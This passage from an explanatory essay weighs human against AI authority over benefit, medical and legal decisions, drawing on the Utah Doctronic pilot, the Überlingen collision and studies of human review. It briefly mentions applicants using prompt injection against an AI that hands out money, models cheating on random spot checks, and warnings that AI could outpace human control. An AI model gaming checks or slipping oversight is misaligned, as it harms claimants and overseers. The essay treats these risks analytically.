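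Some harms appear only across many decisions. A platform that removes millions of posts, for example, can gradually narrow what the public can read, even though no single removal matters much. For such harms, Engin and colleagues require an institution that continuously monitors the whole pattern and has the power to correct it, but not necessarily a person in each case.

### A judge who could be judged

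Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from equality between citizens that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. They call this *role-reversibility*. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members go home after the trial and could one day be defendants. They consider this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries came into existence.

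Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, in a passage Frank Pasquale quotes in his 2019 Jotwell review of their article, that the judge and the person judged should each be able to see the process as their own. The judge should be able to say that we have imposed these limits on ourselves, and that someone else happens to have to answer to them in this case. The person judged should be able to say that we run this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be carrying it out. An AI judge cannot honestly say that it shares the limits it imposes, because it will never be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

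Pasquale extends the idea to officials who decide on benefits. He thinks they owe a claimant a hearing before someone who can feel what losing the money would mean. He also cites *Morgan v. United States*, which held that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. The sign-off design does badly by this standard because the officer hears nobody and usually reads only the draft letter.

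An obvious objection is that human judges are inconsistent. The bail judges studied by Kleinberg and colleagues could be arrested like anyone else, yet the strict ones were still strict with the wrong people. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this kind of evidence and say that role-reversibility has value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. The data therefore don't refute their argument, but it remains unclear how much accuracy one should give up for role-reversibility. Pritchard might reasonably prefer eleven points from a machine to four from a fellow citizen. An agency can reduce the trade-off by showing a person the machine's score and letting them decide, although they may simply follow the score.

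It is also unclear how far ordinary officials meet the standard. A juror is a member of the public on temporary duty, but a senior judge is much less likely than most people to be prosecuted, and a well-paid official may never need an income-based benefit. Illness is different, since Pritchard's caseworker could develop multiple sclerosis too. The argument is strongest for juries and weakens as the people who judge become a separate class from the people they judge.

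Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. Role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which an AI judge might achieve in another way. For example, human judges may refrain from cruelty because they could be judged next, but a machine with no cruel impulses may not need that restraint. Ebrahimi Afrouzi still opposes AI judges, but objects instead to how they reach their predictions.

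Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that some of the value lies in the relationship itself. If self-government means that citizens apply their laws to one another, a machine that produces the same verdicts cannot replace them. This will not persuade someone who thinks that writing the laws is enough for citizens to govern themselves, as in Kieffaber's imagined republic. The disagreement is about what democracy requires, and facts about AI judges will do little to resolve it.

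### Unforeseen cases and mercy

Suppose Pritchard's agency awards points for what a claimant can do "on most days". The rule's writer had steady conditions in mind, but Pritchard's condition changes from week to week. A caseworker who reads her file may notice that the rule does not fit and ask what it was meant to achieve. Law has long had room for this kind of correction. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes mercy as a way to temper the harshness of general rules in particular circumstances. It cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who compares the merciful judge to a reader of a novel who considers a person's whole story, not just one act.

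*Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy in a stricter sense, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. Suppose a careful reader would give Pritchard seven points, one short of the threshold. The rule would then have worked as intended, and an official who paid her anyway would be showing mercy. To do so, the official would need discretion, the legal freedom to choose among outcomes, which a strict eight-point rule does not provide.

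Software can probably help with the first kind of case. A language model given the whole file could flag that the points table does not suit an illness that fluctuates, and might do so more reliably than a caseworker at the end of a shift. Mercy in the strict sense is harder for software. An agency could instruct its system to waive the threshold for one in fifty claimants who score seven, but that would be a lottery. Waiving it for everyone with a dependent child would just create a new rule.

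Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They connect mercy with role-reversibility, since people forgive more easily when they can imagine themselves in the other person's position. In a later lecture, Brennan-Marquez makes the milder claim that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. This is easier to defend, because a model can already recommend leniency and write a moving plea for it. The stronger claim therefore seems to depend on defining mercy as something that only a fellow human can give.

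Critics say that mercy is unfair. The legal scholar Dan Markel argued that it gives an offender less punishment than deserved, treats other offenders unequally and sets aside the results of a democratic process. Volokh worries that human reviewers favour the good-looking and the well-connected. A claimant who writes a touching letter may get mercy that an equally needy but less articulate claimant does not.

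Two American judges, Bibas and Sullivan, took up this problem in a debate described by the Cato Institute. Sullivan stressed predictability and thought it appropriate to limit judges' mercy, partly because the president can already pardon. Bibas agreed that idiosyncratic sentencing is bad, but wanted the community's conscience to shape sentences. The Cato Institute itself suggests giving juries back more of their former role. *American Mercy* (Osler, 2026) responds similarly to complaints about federal clemency. Osler wants to remake the process but keep the power, because clemency softens harsh laws and gives convicted people some hope of redemption.

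An agency could require written reasons for each act of mercy and publish figures on who receives it, which would make favouritism easier to detect. But once the reasons are consistent enough to be fair, somebody can turn them into a rule for software to apply. As an agency makes its mercy fairer, it therefore has less need for a human to grant it, except in cases that resemble no earlier one.

The argument from mercy also justifies only a limited human authority, the power to relieve a claimant of a harsh result. A person with that power could work alongside any of the designs, including an AI council. The argument gives no reason to require a human to confirm an award.

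### Authority that is hard to take back

An agency that automates its decisions may be unable to go back to having people make them. Engin and colleagues call this the *foreclosure* argument and give a benefits system as one example. A decision made today can lock in a technical architecture, concentrate power or remove ways to challenge the system, leaving later citizens with an arrangement they never approved and cannot easily undo.

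A government can keep the legal power to switch off an automated system but find it very hard to use, perhaps most simply because it has lost the staff who could take over the work. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a week and employs 500 caseworkers who each decide 20. It hands the claims to an AI council and keeps 25 caseworkers for appeals. Five years later, auditors discover a serious fault and the minister wants to suspend the council. The remaining caseworkers can decide only 500 claims a week, so the backlog would grow by 9,500 every week until the agency had hired and trained hundreds of people.

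Keeping the caseworkers does not carry the same risk, because the agency can automate later if this turns out to be a mistake. But if caseworkers decide 12% of claims wrongly and the council would decide 8% wrongly, each week of delay adds 400 wrong decisions, each of which harms somebody like Pritchard or the taxpayer.

Supporters of automation can add that human institutions are also hard to change. Governments struggle to close an office or retire an outdated points table, whereas engineers can restore last month's version of a program in an afternoon. Engin and colleagues point out that future citizens cannot consent to today's systems, but the same is true of today's constitutions and pension schemes. However, restoring an old program helps only if it was sound, and it does not bring back 475 caseworkers who knew how to decide a claim without software.

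Concern about more advanced AI strengthens the argument. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute sees significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The institute was writing about the most advanced AI, but its concern also matters for routine decisions because agencies increasingly build their programs on general-purpose models. A program that scores disability claims poses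 no comparable danger, but a government that has lost the staff to work without such programs depends on the underlying models staying controllable.

The foreclosure argument justifies preserving the ability to return to human decisions. An agency could do that by leaving a tenth of its claims with caseworkers, keeping files readable by people, and having the council's authority expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. None of this requires a human to decide every claim, so the argument gives a government a strong reason to automate slowly but only a weak reason never to automate.

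### A design in which AI may only propose

A complete design for giving humans the final say has to settle who controls the system as well as who signs off on each decision. AI systems drafted one such design. A person relayed messages among Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, which could not communicate directly, and asked them to agree on a framework for aligning AI and improving collective human judgement. Their framework allows AI to suggest, analyse and assist, but only human deliberative bodies may decide.

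The framework has four layers. The first is a shared record of evidence, with audit trails and open disagreement. In the second, people and AI systems make the goals and limits of their work explicit. The third is a process for revising those goals as evidence emerges of how the system affects people. The fourth determines who may change the system itself and sets clear limits on the power of AI.

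At Pritchard's agency, this might mean that three models score her file and record where they disagree and any pages none of them could read. A panel of three people reads the file and the disagreements, then decides. A separate group of people sets the agency's aims, including the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, and revises them after reviewing appeal results. Only that group can replace a model or change its instructions.

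This would satisfy most of the conditions that Engin and colleagues set, if the public could hold the panel's members to account. It would also be expensive. If each of the three panel members spends half an hour on a claim, 10,000 claims take 15,000 hours, about a week's work for 430 people. Ten officers clearing 200 letters a day each could get through the same claims in a week. An agency that adopted the framework and then cut the panel's time to save money would return to the sign-off design.

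The organiser of the experiment acknowledged its weaknesses. AI systems have a conflict of interest when they write rules for governing AI, nobody has tried the framework in practice, and it depends heavily on the skill of the people running it. The models also have no careers or status to protect, so they may have overlooked how real committees go wrong. Developers generally train such models to defer to people, so the fact that five of them recommended limits on AI is weak evidence for those limits.

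### Political leaders on human control

Some heads of government now call for human control of AI, though they often ask for something looser than a human final decision. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee of the House of Commons that humans have to remain in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

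These guardrails concern control over AI systems and don't specify who decides individual cases. A benefits agency could let an AI council decide every claim and still meet the first guardrail, as long as officials could detect a failure and intervene. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham spoke of "control at every level", which could include individual decisions, but he also explained it as noticing problems and intervening.

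The American and Chinese statements come closer to the question of who decides, at least for war. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official account was more general and said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges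 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Even the scope of the military understanding is uncertain. Bessent spoke of military decisions in general, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an agreement that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer with two minutes to approve a target that software chose is involved in the decision. A commander who set the software's rules a month earlier and learns of the strike only afterward is arguably involved too.

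## The case for dividing authority by type of decision

Many of the arguments for machines and for humans apply only to some decisions. Huq's case for machines excludes decisions that call for a morally charged judgement, and the argument from mercy supports only a human power to spare people a harsh result. People who hold the third position therefore look first at what kind of decision it is, which parts of it software does well, and who controls the whole system. They think it is a mistake to choose between one human and one machine for each case.

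### Green's alternative to a human in every case

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress that officials must stay free to depart from the algorithm, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them are meant to achieve the same compromise, in which the algorithm supplies accuracy and consistency while the official attends to the individual.

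Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. A policy that relies on them anyway makes a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it could not have defended on its merits, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output. In Joan Pritchard's case, they could blame the officer who had two minutes per letter.

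Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or to let them run unsupervised. He proposes institutional oversight in two stages.

1. *Justification.* The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Green would bar one that violates fundamental rights, fits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human checking it. The agency must also show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works.
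2. *Public approval.* The agency publishes the justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Pritchard's agency could gather the evidence by giving its officers 1,000 old files with known answers, planting errors in some of the draft letters, and counting how many errors the officers catch when they have two minutes per file. If they catch few, the agency cannot cite their signatures as a safeguard.

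The second stage follows from Green's account of frontline work. Judges, police officers and social workers have to follow rules so that they treat everyone alike, but they also have to use discretion to respond to individual circumstances. These aims conflict, and no balance between them is objectively right. How much discretion to automate away is therefore a political choice, and Green wants the public to make it openly.

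Green's test is better suited to algorithms that advise people than to algorithms that replace them. He asks for evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. But the trial with 1,000 files might show that the software does best with no officer involved. Green gives little guidance for that outcome, and supporters of machine authority would challenge him on it.

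### Machines do the work, people check a sample

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, starts from the premise that human attention is scarce. In his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, he proposes that AI do most of the work while people set the goals and check a small part of the results. He calls one of his mechanisms "distilled human judgement".

Suppose this method is used to decide 10,000 benefit claims. Anyone may enter a model, and each model decides every claim. A human jury then studies a random 200 in depth, and the models whose answers best match the jury's get the most weight in deciding the other 9,800. Because the builders don't know which claims the jury will study, their models have to answer every claim as the jury would. The jurors never have to write their values as a formula, since the models infer them from the jury's decisions.

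In September 2025 Buterin warned against giving one AI the power to hand out money, because applicants would try prompt injection wherever they could. He preferred an open market of models, with spot checks that anyone can trigger and a human jury evaluates.

Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but not isolated errors. If a jury checks 2% of claims and a model cheats on 100 of them, there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 is checked. If the model gets only Pritchard's claim wrong, there is a 98% chance that her claim isn't checked. She would depend on her right to trigger a check, which is effectively an appeal.

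The models also reproduce the jury's weaknesses. If the jurors only skim summaries, the winning model will be one whose decisions match their hasty ones. But jurors can take more care when they judge fewer claims. Three jurors spending half an hour on each of 200 claims need 300 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours for all 10,000.

### Criteria for dividing authority

The most familiar criterion is whether a rule settles the outcome or an official has discretion. Some statutes already allow full automation only where the law leaves no discretion. The eight-point threshold leaves none once the score is known, but somebody must first establish the facts, and it takes judgement to decide what a clinic note from a good week shows about a fluctuating illness. An agency that looks only at the last step, applying the rule, will classify too many claims as rule-bound.

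Reversibility matters because one kind of error is often easier to undo than the other. If the agency wrongly pays a claimant, it can try to recover the money, whereas a wrongful refusal could make Pritchard lose her home. This is the reason for letting software grant claims but not refuse them. Suppose the software can safely award half of 10,000 weekly claims, and each caseworker decides 20 of the rest a week. The agency then needs 250 caseworkers instead of 500, or it can keep all 500 and give each remaining claim twice the time. The drawback is that people will learn which kind of file gets an automatic award. If 2% of the 5,000 automatic awards are wrong, the agency makes 100 wrong payments a week that no official has considered.

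A human veto is worth little when there is no time for a person to think. When an agency has days to decide, a lack of time usually means a lack of staff, which results from a budget decision and is a much weaker reason to automate.

Agencies find high volume the most convenient criterion, but by itself it shows only that human decisions cost a lot. A better reason to use it is that an agency that has decided 100,000 similar claims can measure how often its software errs, which it cannot do for a type of case that comes up twice a year.

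Decisions can also involve conflict over values. Two officials may agree on every fact in a child custody case and still disagree about what matters most. In a benefits system, much of this conflict comes up once, when the designer sets the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, so the public can debate that balance before any claim is decided.

American law already assigns different types of decision to different institutions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings move authority to institutions that the Court regards as easier to understand and hold responsible. Major policy choices need clear authorisation from Congress, judges interpret statutes without deferring to the agency, and some civil penalties go to courts and juries. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has been lost, but thinks its remedy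 is weakening expert government. He would have agencies use AI to process masses of claims and comments, and courts, Congress and the public use it to examine the results. Institutions that the public can identify would still make the choices about values.

The criteria can also conflict, and a list does not show which should prevail. A mid-air collision is irreversible, which seems to call for a human to have the final say, but aviation gave priority to the software.

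### When the software outranks the controller

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows fixed rules and does not learn. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. If a collision looks likely, it commands the crew to climb or descend, usually about half a minute or less before the predicted collision. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

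On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision avoidance system on board both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction, but the Tupolev's crew had already started to descend and continued. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The aircraft collided at about 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

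The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either TCAS or the controller alone could have prevented the accident. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it.

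The German accident investigators found in their 2004 report that pilots had incomplete and partly contradictory rules about whether to obey the controller or TCAS. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller against TCAS. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, clarified its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if a controller orders the opposite. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

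TCAS commands take priority over the controller's instructions, but only for seconds, only on vertical movement and only to prevent a collision. Controllers decide the rest of the route. The crew keeps the final say in the cockpit and may disregard a command that would itself endanger the aircraft.

TCAS should have priority over the controller here because its information is fresher, nobody has time to compare two opinions, and everyone agrees on the goal. A benefits office has days to decide, and people disagree about which errors are worse, so the example is weak support for automating the decision on Pritchard's claim. But any agency that divides authority can learn from Überlingen that it must settle in advance who prevails when the human and the machine disagree.

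### Three layers of oversight

Authority over a single case can be separate from authority over the system that decides it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. In *real-time* oversight, someone can stop or change a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In *systemic* oversight, people look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system, or change how staff use it. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital officer orders retraining after reading patient reports.

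A council could therefore decide all routine awards while engineers look for scanning faults and an auditor can suspend the process. But these layers cannot fully replace one another, because systemic oversight, such as that of Baum and Laux's asynchronous auditor, mostly protects later claimants.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. People may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. The last is the most demanding because the overseer must reject bad outputs without spoiling good ones. An agency that only needs someone to handle files the system cannot read can set a lower standard.

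### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a division of authority that changes as evidence accumulates. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend rules for a company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Under one of these agreements, patients have been able to renew about 190 common medicines through the company Doctronic since January 2026, for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

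The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves her identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national record of dispensed medicines and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctors' review of its renewals decreases over three phases.

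| Phase | What doctors review | When | What their review can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, for the first 250 | Before the pharmacy receives it | Harm to that patient |
| 2 | Every renewal, for the next 1,000 | Afterwards | Mostly harm to later patients |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | Mostly faults that affect many patients |

Prescriptions need a doctor's approval only in the first phase. The company could originally leave that phase after 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to the next phase. This is an improvement, since a good record with allergy tablets shows little about blood thinners.

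Even so, 250 is a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 clean reviews, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month in the third phase and doctors review 5% of them, a fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing in a month's sample.

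The system may also lack information a doctor would want. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the office acknowledged that a dispensing record contains no laboratory results, blood pressure readings or clinic notes, and that such information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it argued that ordinary care often does no better, since covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. Missed medication also causes an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but not requiring either for renewal.

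That comparison is fair within limits, and it applies Coglianese and Lai's point about judging software against real officials. It also weakens the main measure of success, how often doctors agree with the AI, because doctors who approve requests quickly will agree with a system that does the same. Doctronic reports 97% agreement. Legion Health's later pilot of psychiatric renewals must exceed 98% on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If both companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's figure would not meet Legion's first standard.

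### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

If the system harms a patient, she can still sue. The agreement preserves her legal remedies against Doctronic, and the company carries malpractice insurance. A licensed doctor's name also appears on every renewal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order".

The doctor is less accountable than this suggests. In the agreement, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against doctors who serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the division has promised not to discipline the doctor for that role alone.

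Doctronic's terms of service were another obstacle, because they said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and it now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But in August researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the terms still capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. Michelle Mello of Stanford has said that the courts have not worked out liability for such systems, mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for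 AI*.

### Where the pilot stands

About three months after the launch, doctors were still authorising every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that, in data the state released later, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor.

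The most recent figures, from local journalists, cover January to September. Of 2,317 requests, the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. The company reports no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision from the office. In mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

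These numbers are too small to show whether the system is safe. But under staged authority, unlike a permanent choice between human and machine, the state can hold the system in its first phase for as long as the evidence is poor.

### When the boundaries move

Critics can object that a line between types of decision will shift after a government draws it. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which people accept one use of AI in healthcare and soon find they have let in far more than they intended. Utah began with renewals of medicines that a doctor had already chosen. By the autumn it had also authorised the company Nolla Health to use AI to diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it, which means starting a new treatment. Two doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage of the acne pilot, and the system may not prescribe pills. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody voted in January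 on whether AI should diagnose patients.

The office has also narrowed Doctronic's authority. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the company's list after doctors and pharmacists raised concerns, and it also removed butalbital, which is used for headaches. Agreements that expire after a year make such corrections easier, because the company has to ask for more time and the state can refuse.

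A boundary can also shift without anyone changing the list of decisions. A vendor may update its model so that the system starts approving cases it used to refer. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to go through a new legal process before using an update that in effect amends the rule the system applies. Caputo would also require a dossier recording each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, so that a court could see what had changed. It will be hard to decide which updates are material. An agency could rerun 5,000 old files through the new version and require approval if the number of changed decisions exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 25.

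### Public review as a formality

Green's second stage depends on people being able to understand a proposal and reject it, which ordinary consultation often doesn't allow. Caputo describes an American agency that took three years to change a single air-quality number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Few citizens could follow such a process, and repeating it for every algorithm would strain any government. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. To approve just those 445 within a year, a legislature would have to get through almost two every working day.

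Utah published its agreement instead of asking for approval. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Perrone (2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The medical board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals. This is better than learning of agreements afterwards, but the group only advises, and under Green's proposal the pilot could not have started without public approval.

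Caputo would rely less on comments and more on audits. Courts would defer to an agency that had tested its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and one test could support thousands of decisions. That would make oversight cheaper, but an audit can only show whether a system meets a standard, not how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Public approval is probably most useful if a government reserves it for such choices and leaves the testing to auditors.

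### Someone must sort the cases

Even a perfect list of criteria has to be applied to each case. If software decides which claims are routine, it also decides which ones a human reviews, and it can be wrong about that for the same reason it is wrong about the claim. Nonalgorithmic quotes the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A system that has missed a hospital letter, for example, would treat Pritchard's file as clear.

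An agency can rely less on the system's own judgement by sorting claims by outcome. Anyone can see that the system has refused a claim, even when it is hard to tell whether it missed a letter. A rule that sends every refusal to a caseworker would catch Pritchard's claim without the software having to flag any uncertainty. The Utah pilots offer another route by letting patients ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. This helps people who know that something is wrong, but a patient who feels well may not know that her kidneys are failing.

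Random checks of the cases the software classifies as routine would show how often it is wrong. If it misclassifies 1% of the 5,000 awards it treats as routine each week, it makes 50 mistakes, and a weekly sample of 100 would contain one on average. After a few months the agency would have a usable estimate of the error rate and could narrow the automatic category.

Sorting by outcome still sends about 5,000 claims a week to people, including most of the difficult ones. A caseworker who has a target to meet and gets Pritchard's refusal with the machine's four points at the top of the file is in the same position as the officer with 200 letters. Green would ask the agency to prove that this caseworker finds the hospital letter.

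## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A caseworker who finds Joan Pritchard's hospital letter corrects one of the system's errors, but the same caseworker may also overturn a refusal that was right. The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. Whether it does depends on both the errors reviewers correct and the right decisions they overturn.

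### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer fixes a share *h* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct decisions. Review raises accuracy only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share in which she introduces an error. For example, a reviewer might check 10,000 claims and wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions, which sounds like a low rate.

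| System's error rate | Errors available to fix | Correct decisions she spoils | Share of errors she must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 240 | more than 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 | more than 27% |
| 5% | 500 | 285 | more than 57% |
| 2% | 200 | 294 | impossible |

Almost any attentive reviewer improves the accuracy of a poor system. But once the system's error rate falls below about 2.9%, this reviewer lowers accuracy even if she catches every error. An agency that buys a better system without changing its review procedure can therefore end up with reviewers who introduce more errors than they correct, even if they work as carefully as before.

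Leaving correct decisions alone matters as much as catching errors. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer spoils 3% of its correct decisions, she has to fix 57% of its errors to break even. If she spoils only 1%, she has to fix 19%. Planting errors in the queue, as the EDPS checklist suggests, measures only the share of errors that reviewers fix (*h*). The agency also has to count how often they overturn correct decisions (*f*).

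The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may reasonably disagree. Suppose a caseworker reviews only refusals, 5% of which are wrong, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful award. The caseworker then needs to fix only about 14% of the wrongful refusals to do more good than harm. This is a strong argument for reviewing refusals, but it depends on how much worse the agency considers a wrongful refusal, which no experiment can determine.

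### Do people and machines do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Pritchard's caseworker does.

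People and AI working together did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The combination did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. An agency that must keep human decision-makers can therefore expect AI advice to help them on average. An agency that is free to choose, and cares only about the outcome the researchers measured, would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

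The average combines opposite effects, as one would expect from the arithmetic. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, and about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

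The kind of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a benefits decision does, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating text or images showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the pooled figure is a poor predictor of the result in any particular office. It also covers systems only up to the middle of 2023. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no clear overall effect.

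### When checking turns into confirming

Automation bias is closely related to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who has seen the system's answer may look for reasons why it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested reviewers on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They picked questions on which lay people would have little knowledge, and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Its initial answers were right on three questions out of four.

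In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They got 55% right on their own. After questioning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question, they got 71% right, but they would have got 75% right by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

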